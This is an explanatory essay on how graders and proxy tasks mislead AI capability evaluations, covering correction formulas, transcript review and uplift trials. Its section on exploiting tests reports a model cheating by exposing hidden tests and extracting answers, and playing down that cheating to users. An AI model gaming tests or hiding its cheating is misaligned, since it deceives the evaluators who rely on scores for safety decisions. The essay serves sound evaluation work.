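Most evaluations of AI agents use a fixed test, a program that compares the model's answer with a stored one or inspects the final state of a machine. Fixed tests are fast and usually consistent, but they accept only the solutions their authors foresaw. A model judge, a language model that reads an answer against written instructions, can accept an unforeseen solution. But its verdict may depend on the answer's style, or change when it grades the same answer again. Human experts handle unusual cases best, though they are slow and expensive and sometimes disagree.

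Any of these graders can reject correct work or accept wrong work. A model can also get its answer accepted by exploiting the test, for example by finding the expected answer in a file the testers left accessible. Fixed tests are especially vulnerable to this because the output they check is correct even when the model has exploited the test.

*Veritas* (2026) audits the official graders of six benchmarks and confirms defects by running right and wrong answers through the graders. Five of the six benchmarks appear here.

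| Benchmark | Grader | Tasks audited | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | A program for each task | 82 | 27 accept a wrong answer or reject a right one |
| τ²-bench | Comparison with an expected final state and expected actions | 146 | 33 accept a near miss, and the state comparison in another 24 accepts an attempt that does nothing |
| MCP-Atlas | One model judge for all tasks | 500 | 72 change verdict on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
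| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tests on the final state | 66 | 6 accept a corrupted output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | Tests on the final state | 70 | 3 accept a corrupted output |

These counts are minimums, since the auditors could confirm a defect only if they thought of an answer that exposed it. A single bug can also affect many tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026) dropped all 37 of its Terminal-Bench tasks, 35 of them because the program that read the test output counted skipped tests as passes.

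For an inability argument, the dangerous error is rejecting correct work. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for this error in 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The agents were operating websites and desktop programs. Two model judges read every attempt, and two groups of people independently labelled 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The researchers found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the attempts, the agent had done the task and the grader rejected its work. In the other 4.7%, the task was broken, such as a request to show the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery.

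If 10.7% of the hypothetical developer's 54 recorded failures were actually successes, the model would have solved about six more tasks, reaching the threshold of 12. The real error rate on the developer's tasks is probably lower, because a hacking task with a single correct flag is easier to grade than a web task. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, whose grader checks particular database records, compared with 5 among 23 on WebArena, whose grader matches text, web addresses and page contents.

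### Sensitivity, specificity and the correction

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real successes it accepts, and its specificity is the share of real failures it rejects. Dong and colleagues measured a different quantity, the share of recorded failures that are wrong. When real successes are rare, a grader can miss 30% of them and still be wrong about only 4% of the failures it records, so a low error rate among recorded failures is weak evidence of good sensitivity.

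Let θ be the true success rate and p the rate that the grader reports. The grader accepts a share of the real successes, and it also accepts some real failures:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

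Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. It works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, meaning the grader does better than guessing.

Sampling error would remain even with a perfect grader. The 60 tasks are a sample of the many hacking tasks the developer could have written, and a different 60 would have given a somewhat different score. For 6 successes in 60, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 20%, so its upper end already reaches the developer's threshold.

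Now suppose that the scoring program has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98. The corrected estimate is

(0.10 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.68 ≈ 12%

Applying the same formula to both ends of the sampling interval gives a range of about 4% to 27%. The best estimate is still under 20%, but the data are compatible with a true rate well above that.

The developer could also correct the threshold. If the true rate were exactly 20%, this program would report 0.20 × 0.68 + 0.02 = 15.6%, or a little over 9 tasks. The threshold for concluding that the model is unable should therefore be fewer than 10 tasks logged as solved, not fewer than 12. The run with 20 million tokens per attempt had 10. If the program makes the same errors at that budget, the corrected estimate is about 22%, or 13 tasks, and the inability claim fails on the best estimate as well as on the interval.

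Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect grader reports too high a score when a model's true success rate is below a certain point, and too low a score when it is above. A judge that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones overstates any true rate below 75%. For the invented program, that point is about 6%, so the grader understates the success rate of any model that solves more than 6% of the tasks, including one right at the threshold.

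### The hand-checked sample

The two figures have to come from human judgments. Suppose the developer collects 70 attempts by other models at similar practice tasks. Two security experts decide which attempts really broke in, without seeing the program's verdicts. They count 20 real successes, of which the program accepted 14 (0.70), and 50 real failures, of which it rejected 49 (0.98). In the six successes it rejected, the model had found the flag but submitted it with extra text. In the one failure it accepted, an error message had displayed the flag.

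The attempts come from outside the 60 tasks because the test contains too few real successes to measure sensitivity. A developer who checks only attempts recorded as failures, or only those recorded as successes, cannot calculate either figure without also estimating how common each verdict is.

Twenty successes give only a rough estimate of the grader's sensitivity. With 14 of 20 accepted, the 95% interval for sensitivity is 0.48 to 0.85, and the corrected score falls from 17% to 10% across that range. With 140 of 200 accepted, the interval would be 0.63 to 0.76, and the corrected score would stay between 11% and 13%.

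Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected score that includes this uncertainty. Here n is the number of test runs, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of real successes and real failures in the hand-checked sample:

Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1)²

The first term shrinks as the developer runs more tests, and the other two shrink only as people check more attempts. In one of their examples, a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9 reports a 30% success rate. Getting an interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 hand-checked answers, however many test answers the judge grades. They advise checking about ten answers of each type first, then using the results to decide which type needs more.

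In the invented case, Lee and colleagues' recommended interval runs from 0% to about 29%. Around 70% of the variance comes from having only 60 tasks, so adding tasks would narrow the interval more than extra checking would. With 300 tasks, a perfect grader and the same 10% score, the interval would be 7% to 14%. Five attempts at each of the same 60 tasks would not narrow it this much, because repeated attempts give no information about tasks that the developer did not write.

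The correction has a weakness in an inability argument, because allowing for false successes lowers the estimate and makes the model look safer. Here that allowance is based on the grader passing one of 50 failures. A cautious author can set specificity to 1 and correct only for successes the grader wrongly rejected. The estimate is then 14%, or 21% if sensitivity is at the bottom of its interval.

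*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to real data. A model judged whether the points in each of 65,704 pairs, taken from different reviews of scientific papers, were similar. People had checked 164 of its verdicts, which gave a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. To get an interval, the researchers repeatedly resampled whole papers at random and drew new values for sensitivity and specificity. The hand-checked sample contained no pairs in which people wrote both reviews. The researchers assume that the error rates carry over to such pairs, which they call plausible but untested.

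Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of test items changes if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found judges whose errors also depended on which model had written the answer. He had Mistral Large grade two smaller models on biology exam questions and computed sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. It was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. The correction divides by this number, so a value of 0.09 multiplies any error in the inputs more than tenfold. In one subject, reusing one model's figures for another led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

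The hypothetical developer's hand-checked sample came from other models, and a new model might format its flags differently. A developer therefore needs a fresh hand-checked sample for each new model.

Planting answers already known to be right or wrong is a useful supplement that takes less work. *VerifierBench* requires known wrong answers to expose a grader that always accepts, known right answers to expose one that always rejects, and valid variants to expose one that accepts only the reference solution. Submitting a correct flag surrounded by extra text would have revealed the invented program's fault in a minute. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists other faults worth planting, including wrong numerical tolerances, incomplete coverage and tests that do not match the task's instructions.

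### Model judges

Tests of refusal and other open-ended behaviour usually need a model judge, and developers often check a judge once on ordinary answers before relying on it everywhere. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four published safety judges against 6,642 human labels. The labelled responses came from four models under several kinds of attack designed to get harmful answers. The judges' accuracy often fell to near chance. Many attacks also looked more successful than they were because judges mistook the resulting text for harmful content.

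The labels cover only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the many plain refusals that are easy to grade. The result therefore overstates how often judges are wrong across all responses. It better reflects their error rate on the cases that matter for a safety argument, in which the model may have given harmful help.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. It also warns against raw agreement figures. If two judges each call 95% of responses safe at random, they will agree about 90% of the time without having read anything. A chance-corrected measure removes this effect:

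(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 0 for two judges who agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 for two who always agree.

Even a good judge can be misleading when the behaviour it looks for is rare. *SARSteer* (2025), which describes a safeguard for models that process audio, had people check 500 of its judge's verdicts. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, all of them clear refusals followed by harmless discussion of the topic. This gives a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.86. (The paper puts the miss rate at 3 in 500, but only the 186 unsafe responses belong in the denominator.)

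Suppose the same judge had graded the hypothetical refusal test, in which the model appeared to comply with 15% of new harmful prompts. Correcting for the judge's errors would cut that rate to about 1.5%, since most of the apparent failures would be false alarms. The paper argues that its safeguard is, if anything, better than reported, which is right for a judge that overcounts failures. A developer whose judge tended to miss real failures could not make this argument.

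### Reading the transcripts

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a grader is wrong but not why. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators can learn why only by reading the record of what an agent saw, did and submitted. They read hundreds of agent logs and compared the problems they found with reports from METR, Apollo Research, AISI and CAISI. Scores are too high when agents look up answers or alter the scoring code, and too low when graders reject good work. A scoring bug in one set of software tasks understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and overly strict numerical limits in another benchmark understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17%.

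The main case study is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent plays a customer service worker who must follow an airline's written policy. The researchers had results from 13 models on 50 tasks. They began with tasks that almost no model passed and tasks on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. Two model judges then read the failed runs along with the policy and the answer key, but without the recorded result, and decided whether each run should have passed. Afterwards, the researchers checked every task by hand.

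The researchers found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine the expected answer broke the airline's own policy, in eight the instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong. The benchmark's main measure is the chance that a model passes a task five times in a row. The models averaged 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies an average of under 2% on the faulty ones. The researchers removed the faulty tasks instead of regrading them, so 40.0% is the models' score on the remaining 25 tasks, not the score they should have had on all 50.

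A team at Amazon had separately checked the same 50 tasks. The two human teams agreed on 41 tasks, or 82%, and the two model judges agreed on 40. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.64 between the human teams and 0.54 between the models. Against the researchers' own labels, the models found 92% and 96% of the faulty tasks, but a quarter to a third of the tasks they flagged were sound. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, since the researchers settled their labels after seeing the models' first results. They still support using models to flag suspicious runs and leaving the decision to people.

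Kirgis and colleagues defend using model judges to review transcripts against the objection that the judges' own grading would then need checking. They argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than doing the task, and that people can check a sample of the labels. They also advise counting how often a problem occurs in successes and failures separately, because cheating that occurs almost entirely in failed runs, for instance, has not inflated the score.

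The audit of SWE-bench Verified had already shown that close reading can find problems in fixed tests. The judges in the τ-Bench study did not see the recorded result, and the invented developer's staff should reread the 54 failures the same way.

### When the model exploits the test

Reviewers can also find successes that the model did not earn. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an evaluation's result can depend on how testers treat these successes.

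METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On its software tasks, it detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

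| Treatment of cheated attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The cheated tasks are like the others |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model could have done the task honestly |

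No row is safe to rely on. A cheated attempt shows that the model took a shortcut but gives little evidence of what it would have done without one. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. According to the news site The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview had earlier scored at least 16 hours, so how METR treats cheating determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below that model or far above it.

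Suppose that a safety argument required a time horizon below 40 hours, about one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass if cheated attempts counted as failures and fail under either of the other treatments. Counting cheats as failures is the right choice for ranking models by honest work, but it is lenient in an inability argument because it lowers the measured time horizon, making the requirement easier to meet.

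OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises METR's finding without giving any of the three estimates, so a reader of the card alone cannot see how far apart they are. OpenAI suggests the behaviour may come from training the model to follow instructions and persist. The card also reports that AISI saw GPT-5.6 Sol attempt to cheat in 12% of samples in its hacking tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. In one impossible task, the model ran code on an outside service using non-sensitive credentials and set off a security alert at AISI.

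In the invented evaluation, 12% would be about 7 tasks. A model might solve 6 of the 60 tasks honestly, exploit the test on 7 and fail the other 47. Its score is 10% if the exploits count as failures, 11% if the developer discards them and 22% if they count as successes. Only the last score is above the threshold. The developer has good reason to take that score seriously, because breaking into a badly secured test server is itself hacking. A shortcut such as reading a flag from an error message is much weaker evidence of skill, so the developer has to look at what each exploit involved.

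OpenAI's rules differ between tests. In a test of how well a model can improve other models, a judge gives cheated trials a score of zero. In ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits, a success counts only if a judge confirms that the model used the intended vulnerability. Both rules lower the score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) treats refusals more cautiously on a set of biology questions, reporting both the original score and the score with every refusal counted as correct. GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 65% by the first method and 83.8% by the second, against an expert baseline of 80%, so there too the scoring rule alone determined whether the model beat the baseline.

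The same approach works for cheated runs. A developer making an inability claim should report the score with cheats counted as successes. If that score is still below the threshold, uncertainty about the cheated runs doesn't affect the claim. Otherwise, the developer should close the loophole and rerun those tasks, since only a new attempt can show what the model can do without it. This depends on detecting the cheating. AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or omitted its cheating in messages to the user while calling it cheating in its reasoning, so reviewers need the reasoning as well as the final answer.

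### The grader entry for the invented evaluation

A confidence argument should cite four checks on the grader. The last column gives the invented developer's position.

| Check | What the argument should report | Invented evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-checked sample | How many real successes and failures people checked, how the developer chose them, and the sensitivity and specificity with their intervals | 20 successes and 50 failures, all from other models; sensitivity between 0.48 and 0.85 |
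| Agreement between graders | Chance-corrected agreement between people who labelled independently, and how they settled disagreements | Two experts, but no record of how often they agreed |
| Transcript review | Which runs, who read them, whether readers could see the verdict, and what they found | All runs read, but with the verdicts visible |
| Rule for cheated runs | A definition of cheating and a scoring rule, both written before the test, and the score under the other treatments | None |

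The developer cannot yet claim that the true number of solved tasks is below 12. The corrected estimate is about 7 tasks at 2 million tokens per attempt and 13 at 20 million. Much of the grader error is easy to remove. The developer can change the program to accept flags with extra text around them, rescore the saved submissions, and have the two experts regrade all 60 runs at each budget without seeing the verdicts. A direct count would then replace the correction formula, which is more useful when there are thousands of runs, too many to read. Regrading would not reduce the sampling error. With only 60 tasks, even a perfectly graded score of 10% has an interval that reaches the 12-task threshold.

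## Justifying test tasks that stand in for the real danger

The last entry in the hypothetical developer's confidence argument concerns its proxy tasks, which stand in for the real harmful activity. The developer claims that a model that solves fewer than 12 of the 60 tasks cannot give a non-expert the skill of an apprentice. Better elicitation, clean training data and an accurate grader would make the score more reliable, but it would still measure performance on only those 60 tasks.

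Testers use proxies because they can't test the real activity. Breaking into a company's network without permission is a crime. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds that directly testing people on tasks such as developing biological weapons raises ethical and security concerns. A realistic test can also be too dangerous to publish, which makes it hard for outsiders to check.

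Even safe tests take more time and labor as they get more realistic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners ordinary laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The trial lasted eight weeks and took more than 20,000 hours of the participants' time. Companies had released newer models before the results came out.

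### What a pass and a fail can show

Let D mean that a model has the dangerous ability and P that it passes the proxy. People draw two inferences from such a test:

- P → D: a model that passes has the ability.
- not P → not D: a model that fails lacks the ability.

An inability argument requires that any model that fails the test tasks lacks the dangerous ability. This is logically the same as saying that every model with the dangerous ability would pass (D → P).

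A test task that is easier than the dangerous task is informative when a model fails it, and a harder one is informative when the model passes. Suppose a coach wants to know who can swim across a river. Anyone who can't swim one length of a pool can't cross the river, but someone who can may still be unable to cross it. Anyone who can swim the English Channel can cross the river, but so can most people who can't swim the Channel.

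For the hypothetical developer, D → P means that any model able to raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level would solve at least 12 of the 60 tasks. A model that is bad at hacking but good at teaching it would be a counterexample. The score measures what the model can do alone, but the safety claim is about what a person can do with its help.

### Fitting the claim to the test

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) offer a way to judge the gap between a test task and the real danger, borrowed from psychological testing. They treat validity as a relation between a test result and a claim, so a test can be valid for one claim and invalid for another.

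Their procedure starts with the claim. The person making it first decides whether it concerns a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on questions from a particular textbook, or a construct, which is abstract, such as mathematical reasoning. They then ask whether the claim is about the thing the test measured, and whether inferring one from the other relies on a further construct. For example, a model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably answer textbook questions on linear algebra, but the same result is much weaker evidence that the model reasons about mathematics like a human expert. A wider gap between the test and the claim requires more evidence.

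Three of their types of validity matter most here:

- Construct validity is whether the test measures the intended ability. A model might fail hacking puzzles because it doesn't know the conventions of hacking contests.
- Content validity is whether the test covers all the relevant cases. If most of the 60 tasks involved websites, the score would reveal little about attacks on factory equipment.
- External validity, as in the EU's Code of Practice, is whether the result holds outside the test. A practice system has no security staff who might notice an intruder, and no careless staff who might help one.

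They also list criterion validity (whether a test agrees with a trusted standard or predicts later outcomes) and consequential validity (the effects of using the test).

Salaudeen and colleagues argue against discarding a test just because it can't support the broadest claim people make from it. For a safety argument, this suggests narrowing the claim until the test supports it, which usually takes less work than building a better test.

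### Grounds for trusting a failure

One justification for a proxy task is that every attacker must complete it as a step. If a model can't help with that step, it can't enable an attack by someone who would need its help there. The argument fails if attackers can skip the step, manage it unaided or get help elsewhere. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience for security, because the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic skills. A model that fails tests of advanced laboratory work might still help somebody along that path. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 5 of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks, so some people don't need a model's help with them.

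A developer can also argue that the proxy is easier than the real activity, so a model that fails the proxy would fail the real activity too. But people judge difficulty badly. When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of beginners would complete the core tasks with only the internet and 40.4% with AI. Experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, but the results were 6.6% with only the internet and 5.2% with AI. The researchers had also expected beginners to struggle with growing cells, but more than half of those without AI succeeded.

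A proxy is rarely easier than the real task in every respect. The trial supplied materials and a working laboratory, which a real beginner would have to find, but it barred participants from asking anyone for help or studying at home. Making a task easier can also remove the part where AI helps most. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices a hard virology exercise together with the paper that contained the key method. Those with AI scored 53% and those without scored 58%. The researchers suspect that AI made no difference because nobody had to search for the method. Omitted instructions and model refusals also affected this exercise.

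If there are several routes to the harm, the developer can test all of them. This argument works only if the list of routes is complete, which is hard to prove. Each added route also requires more testing, and separate tests can miss what a model achieves by combining skills.

The remaining way to justify a proxy task is calibration, which means showing that scores on it predict real outcomes. This would be the most convincing justification, because it replaces judgement about difficulty with measurement, but the data don't exist because serious harms are rare and the people who cause them hide what they did.

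Checking test results against real-world harm can be hard even when the law requires reporting, as it does for self-driving cars. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines California's records of disengagements, in which a human takes over from the car, and federal crash reports. Companies test on different roads and in different conditions, so their records are hard to compare, and crash counts without mileage can't be turned into rates. A study of Waymo's cars had mileage data, but it covered 7.14 million miles, and proving a difference in severe outcomes would take hundreds of millions. AI developers have less data on outcomes. They may see what a user typed but rarely learn what the user did next.

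Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking proxies against other safe tasks instead. They would place tasks on a common scale of similarity and require a proxy to predict performance on similar tasks before anyone extends the result to dissimilar ones. They suggest requiring an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation. A proxy at exactly 0.25 would reduce the typical prediction error by only about 13%. That is a low standard for a release decision, and the dangerous task remains untested.

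### The evidence on loss of control

Loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system, is among the hardest dangers to test directly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) applied Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and a model's ability to copy itself.

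Some studies covered more than one property, which gave 25 study-property pairs. Three of the researchers independently scored each pair on three kinds of validity and settled differences by majority vote. Their scores were as follows.

| Kind of validity | Reasonable | Proceed with caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External | 0 | 24 | 1 |

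A pairing with any insufficient score counted as "speculative". Otherwise, the scores determined whether the evidence was weak or strong, and the study's result determined whether it counted for or against the property. Six of the eight properties, including strategic deception, were rated "weakly plausible". Self-copying was rated "speculative" because the evidence conflicted, and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities.

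Only one pairing earned a strong label, and it was evidence against a property. It came from Google DeepMind's situational-awareness tests, which the models failed. It qualified despite a cautionary score for external validity because the rules require only two reasonable scores out of three. A safety argument that cited this result would therefore depend on the least secure part of the evidence, the inference that models that fail the test also lack the ability elsewhere. The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and there is newer evidence that models' awareness of being tested has influenced alignment results.

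Stricter raters would score six of the eight properties as speculative, while more generous raters would score the evidence for agency and strategic deception as strong.

Uuk and colleagues left out criterion validity because no accepted standard exists for these properties. They also suspect that high external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test would be irresponsible. They describe this as a limit on the evidence researchers can collect, so a developer can't cite the lack of strong evidence of danger as evidence that its model is incapable.

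### Biology tests and laboratory results

Biology offers a more direct comparison, because uplift trials have measured how much AI helps novices both at a computer and in a laboratory. The two trials in this table used models from around mid-2025.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 beginners | 57 novices |
| Assignment | Random | Random for long coding tasks, alternating for the rest |
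| Work | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Eight sets of computer-based tasks, taking up to 13 hours |
| Main result with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | About 17% accuracy |
| Main result with internet only | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |

Zhang and colleagues describe their novices as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, which is still a large gain. On a virology test, novices with AI scored 28%, while experts without it scored 22%.

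The laboratory result is much less certain than "no difference" suggests. So few people completed the core tasks that the ratio of the two success rates could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Pooling all five tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and its members grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

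The trials also differed in their participants and tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the gap between computer-based and laboratory work. Their tasks were most similar in work on DNA fragments. On a computer-based design task, novices scored 78% with AI and 17% without. In the laboratory, the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents, and the AI group requested the right materials about as often as the other group.

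Scores on tests that pose expert questions had suggested a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on practical troubleshooting questions, and Hong and colleagues chose their models for high scores on such tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts, unlike novices, can write these questions in technical language and spot wrong answers. Their participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

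Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, they analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. They also report that models' advice had become more accurate by 2026, so the 2025 result is poor evidence about current models.

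These comparisons mostly test what passing a proxy implies about danger. The models passed the question tests, but the novices who used them gained little in the laboratory. A developer might find that reassuring, but it doesn't show that models that fail the proxy are harmless, which an inability argument requires. Hong and colleagues gave participants only models that had done well. Testing the inference from failure would require including weaker models and checking that they gave no dangerous help.

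Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on whether a model's score can stand in for what a person could do with its help. The models alone usually beat the novices who used them, for example by 49% to 25% on a molecular biology test. In such cases, testing the model alone would overstate the danger, which errs on the side of caution. An exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found some of the questions online, which may explain part of the gap, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's score as an upper limit on what people can do with its help.

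### Practice hacking and real intrusions

A similar study of hacking would compare capture-the-flag scores with the outcomes of real intrusions. The cyber evaluations described in earlier sections can't provide that comparison, because Cybench, Hack The Box and AISI's simulated corporate network are all practice targets. They show that scores on one practice target may not carry over to another. Two models almost always solved the longest of AISI's narrow cyber tasks on a small token budget, but no model completed the simulated corporate attack on a budget that small. Passing the narrow tasks was therefore weak evidence that a model could complete a long attack on the same budget. These results don't settle whether a model could fail the narrow tasks and still carry out a long attack.

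Researchers can test hacking more realistically than biological attacks because companies routinely hire people to attack their own networks. With the owners' consent, a developer could run several models, including weak ones, against real systems and check whether any model that scored below the developer's threshold on the puzzles still got in. Consenting companies may be better defended than typical victims, which would make the weaker models look safer than they are.

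### What a randomised trial adds

A developer that can't calibrate its proxy against real harm can still run an uplift trial. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), random assignment supports the conclusion that access to AI caused a difference in the outcome for the people and period studied. It doesn't show that the outcome was the right one to measure, and the guidelines call a well-measured effect on a poorly chosen outcome "a credible answer to the wrong question". It also doesn't show that the effect would hold for other people, tasks or models.

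They also provide a template for stating results. For the laboratory trial it would read roughly as follows: among 153 beginners doing these tasks over eight weeks, access to AI changed the share who completed the core sequence by −1.4 percentage points compared with the internet alone. Any wider claim needs more evidence. Most participants were undergraduates, recruited in the Boston area and paid by the hour, and a determined attacker might work harder and use the models better. The models also changed during the trial as companies released new ones. Four people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI, though excluding them didn't alter the conclusions.

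An uplift trial therefore measures how much the model helps people, but its tasks are still proxies, and the gap between them and the real danger can be large. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned laboratory work on paper. Reflection did no laboratory validation and describes the result as not statistically significant. The trial also compared Reflection's model with Kimi K3, another company's model, but an inability argument would need a comparison with people who had no AI. If both models gave substantial help, the comparison could show no difference even though neither model was harmless.

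Many earlier trials were also tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory trials from 2025, with eight and ten participants. One found no evidence of uplift, and the other found a trend in favour of AI. If five people used AI and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

The guidelines recommend treating a new effect as established only at p < 0.005, to prevent false positives in a young field. But Vaccaro and colleagues argue, in effect, that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and tests designed to show when an effect is too small to matter.

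Vaccaro and colleagues' approach is safer for an inability argument, because a stricter threshold makes it easier to dismiss a worrying effect as unproven. The guidelines also recommend reporting effect sizes and intervals, which matter more here than the p-value. If the smallest effect of concern were a fivefold increase, as in Vaccaro and colleagues' example, the laboratory trial's upper bound of 2.6 would be reassuring about typical novices with mid-2025 models. The trial would not support an inability claim if a doubling were already a concern.

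### When models pass the proxy

A test becomes saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer separates those that might be dangerous from those that are not. An inability argument loses the test's support earlier, as soon as the model passes the developer's threshold. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes practical biology tasks that several AI companies have used in their safety reports. The researchers compared eight leading models with 175 hours of work by human experts, and the models matched or exceeded the experts. A developer of such a model can no longer cite these tasks as evidence of inability.

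The developer might respond that success on a computer doesn't mean success in a laboratory. The laboratory trial gives this response some support, but the response is a new inability argument and needs its own proxy, such as a laboratory trial of the model in question. It also changes what passing the old test means, and if a pass never indicated danger, the developer should have said so before the model passed.

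Another response is to write harder tasks, but this often weakens the inference from failure. As in the example of the river and the Channel, a model can fail a very hard test and still be capable enough to cause harm. If the invented model solved 12 of the 60 tasks, the developer could replace those with harder ones and bring the score back under 20% without making the model any less capable.

Developers can guard against this by writing down in advance which result would count as crossing the threshold and what they would do next.

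### The proxy entry for the invented evaluation

All 60 tasks ask a model to break into one practice system and find a flag. At least two routes to cyber harm lie outside them:

- Deceiving people. An attacker can use a model to impersonate a colleague convincingly and persuade an employee to reveal a password. This requires fluent writing and some knowledge of the company, and none of the tasks measures either.
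- Attacking many organisations through known flaws. Some organisations are slow to install security updates, and a model could help a non-expert target large numbers of them. This takes organisation and persistence more than skill at puzzles.

If a model fails capture-the-flag puzzles, the usual reasons for treating that failure as evidence of safety don't show that it would also fail to persuade an employee or to run a known attack many times. Persuading an employee doesn't require solving the puzzles, and the puzzles aren't clearly easier than running a known attack many times. The tasks also don't cover every route, and the developer has no data on real outcomes.

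The score can still support a narrower claim. At 20 million tokens per attempt, the scoring program recorded 10 successes in 60 tasks. Allowing for the small number of tasks and for the program's errors, with the correction method from the grader entry, gives a true success rate between about 7% and 42%. The developer can therefore write:

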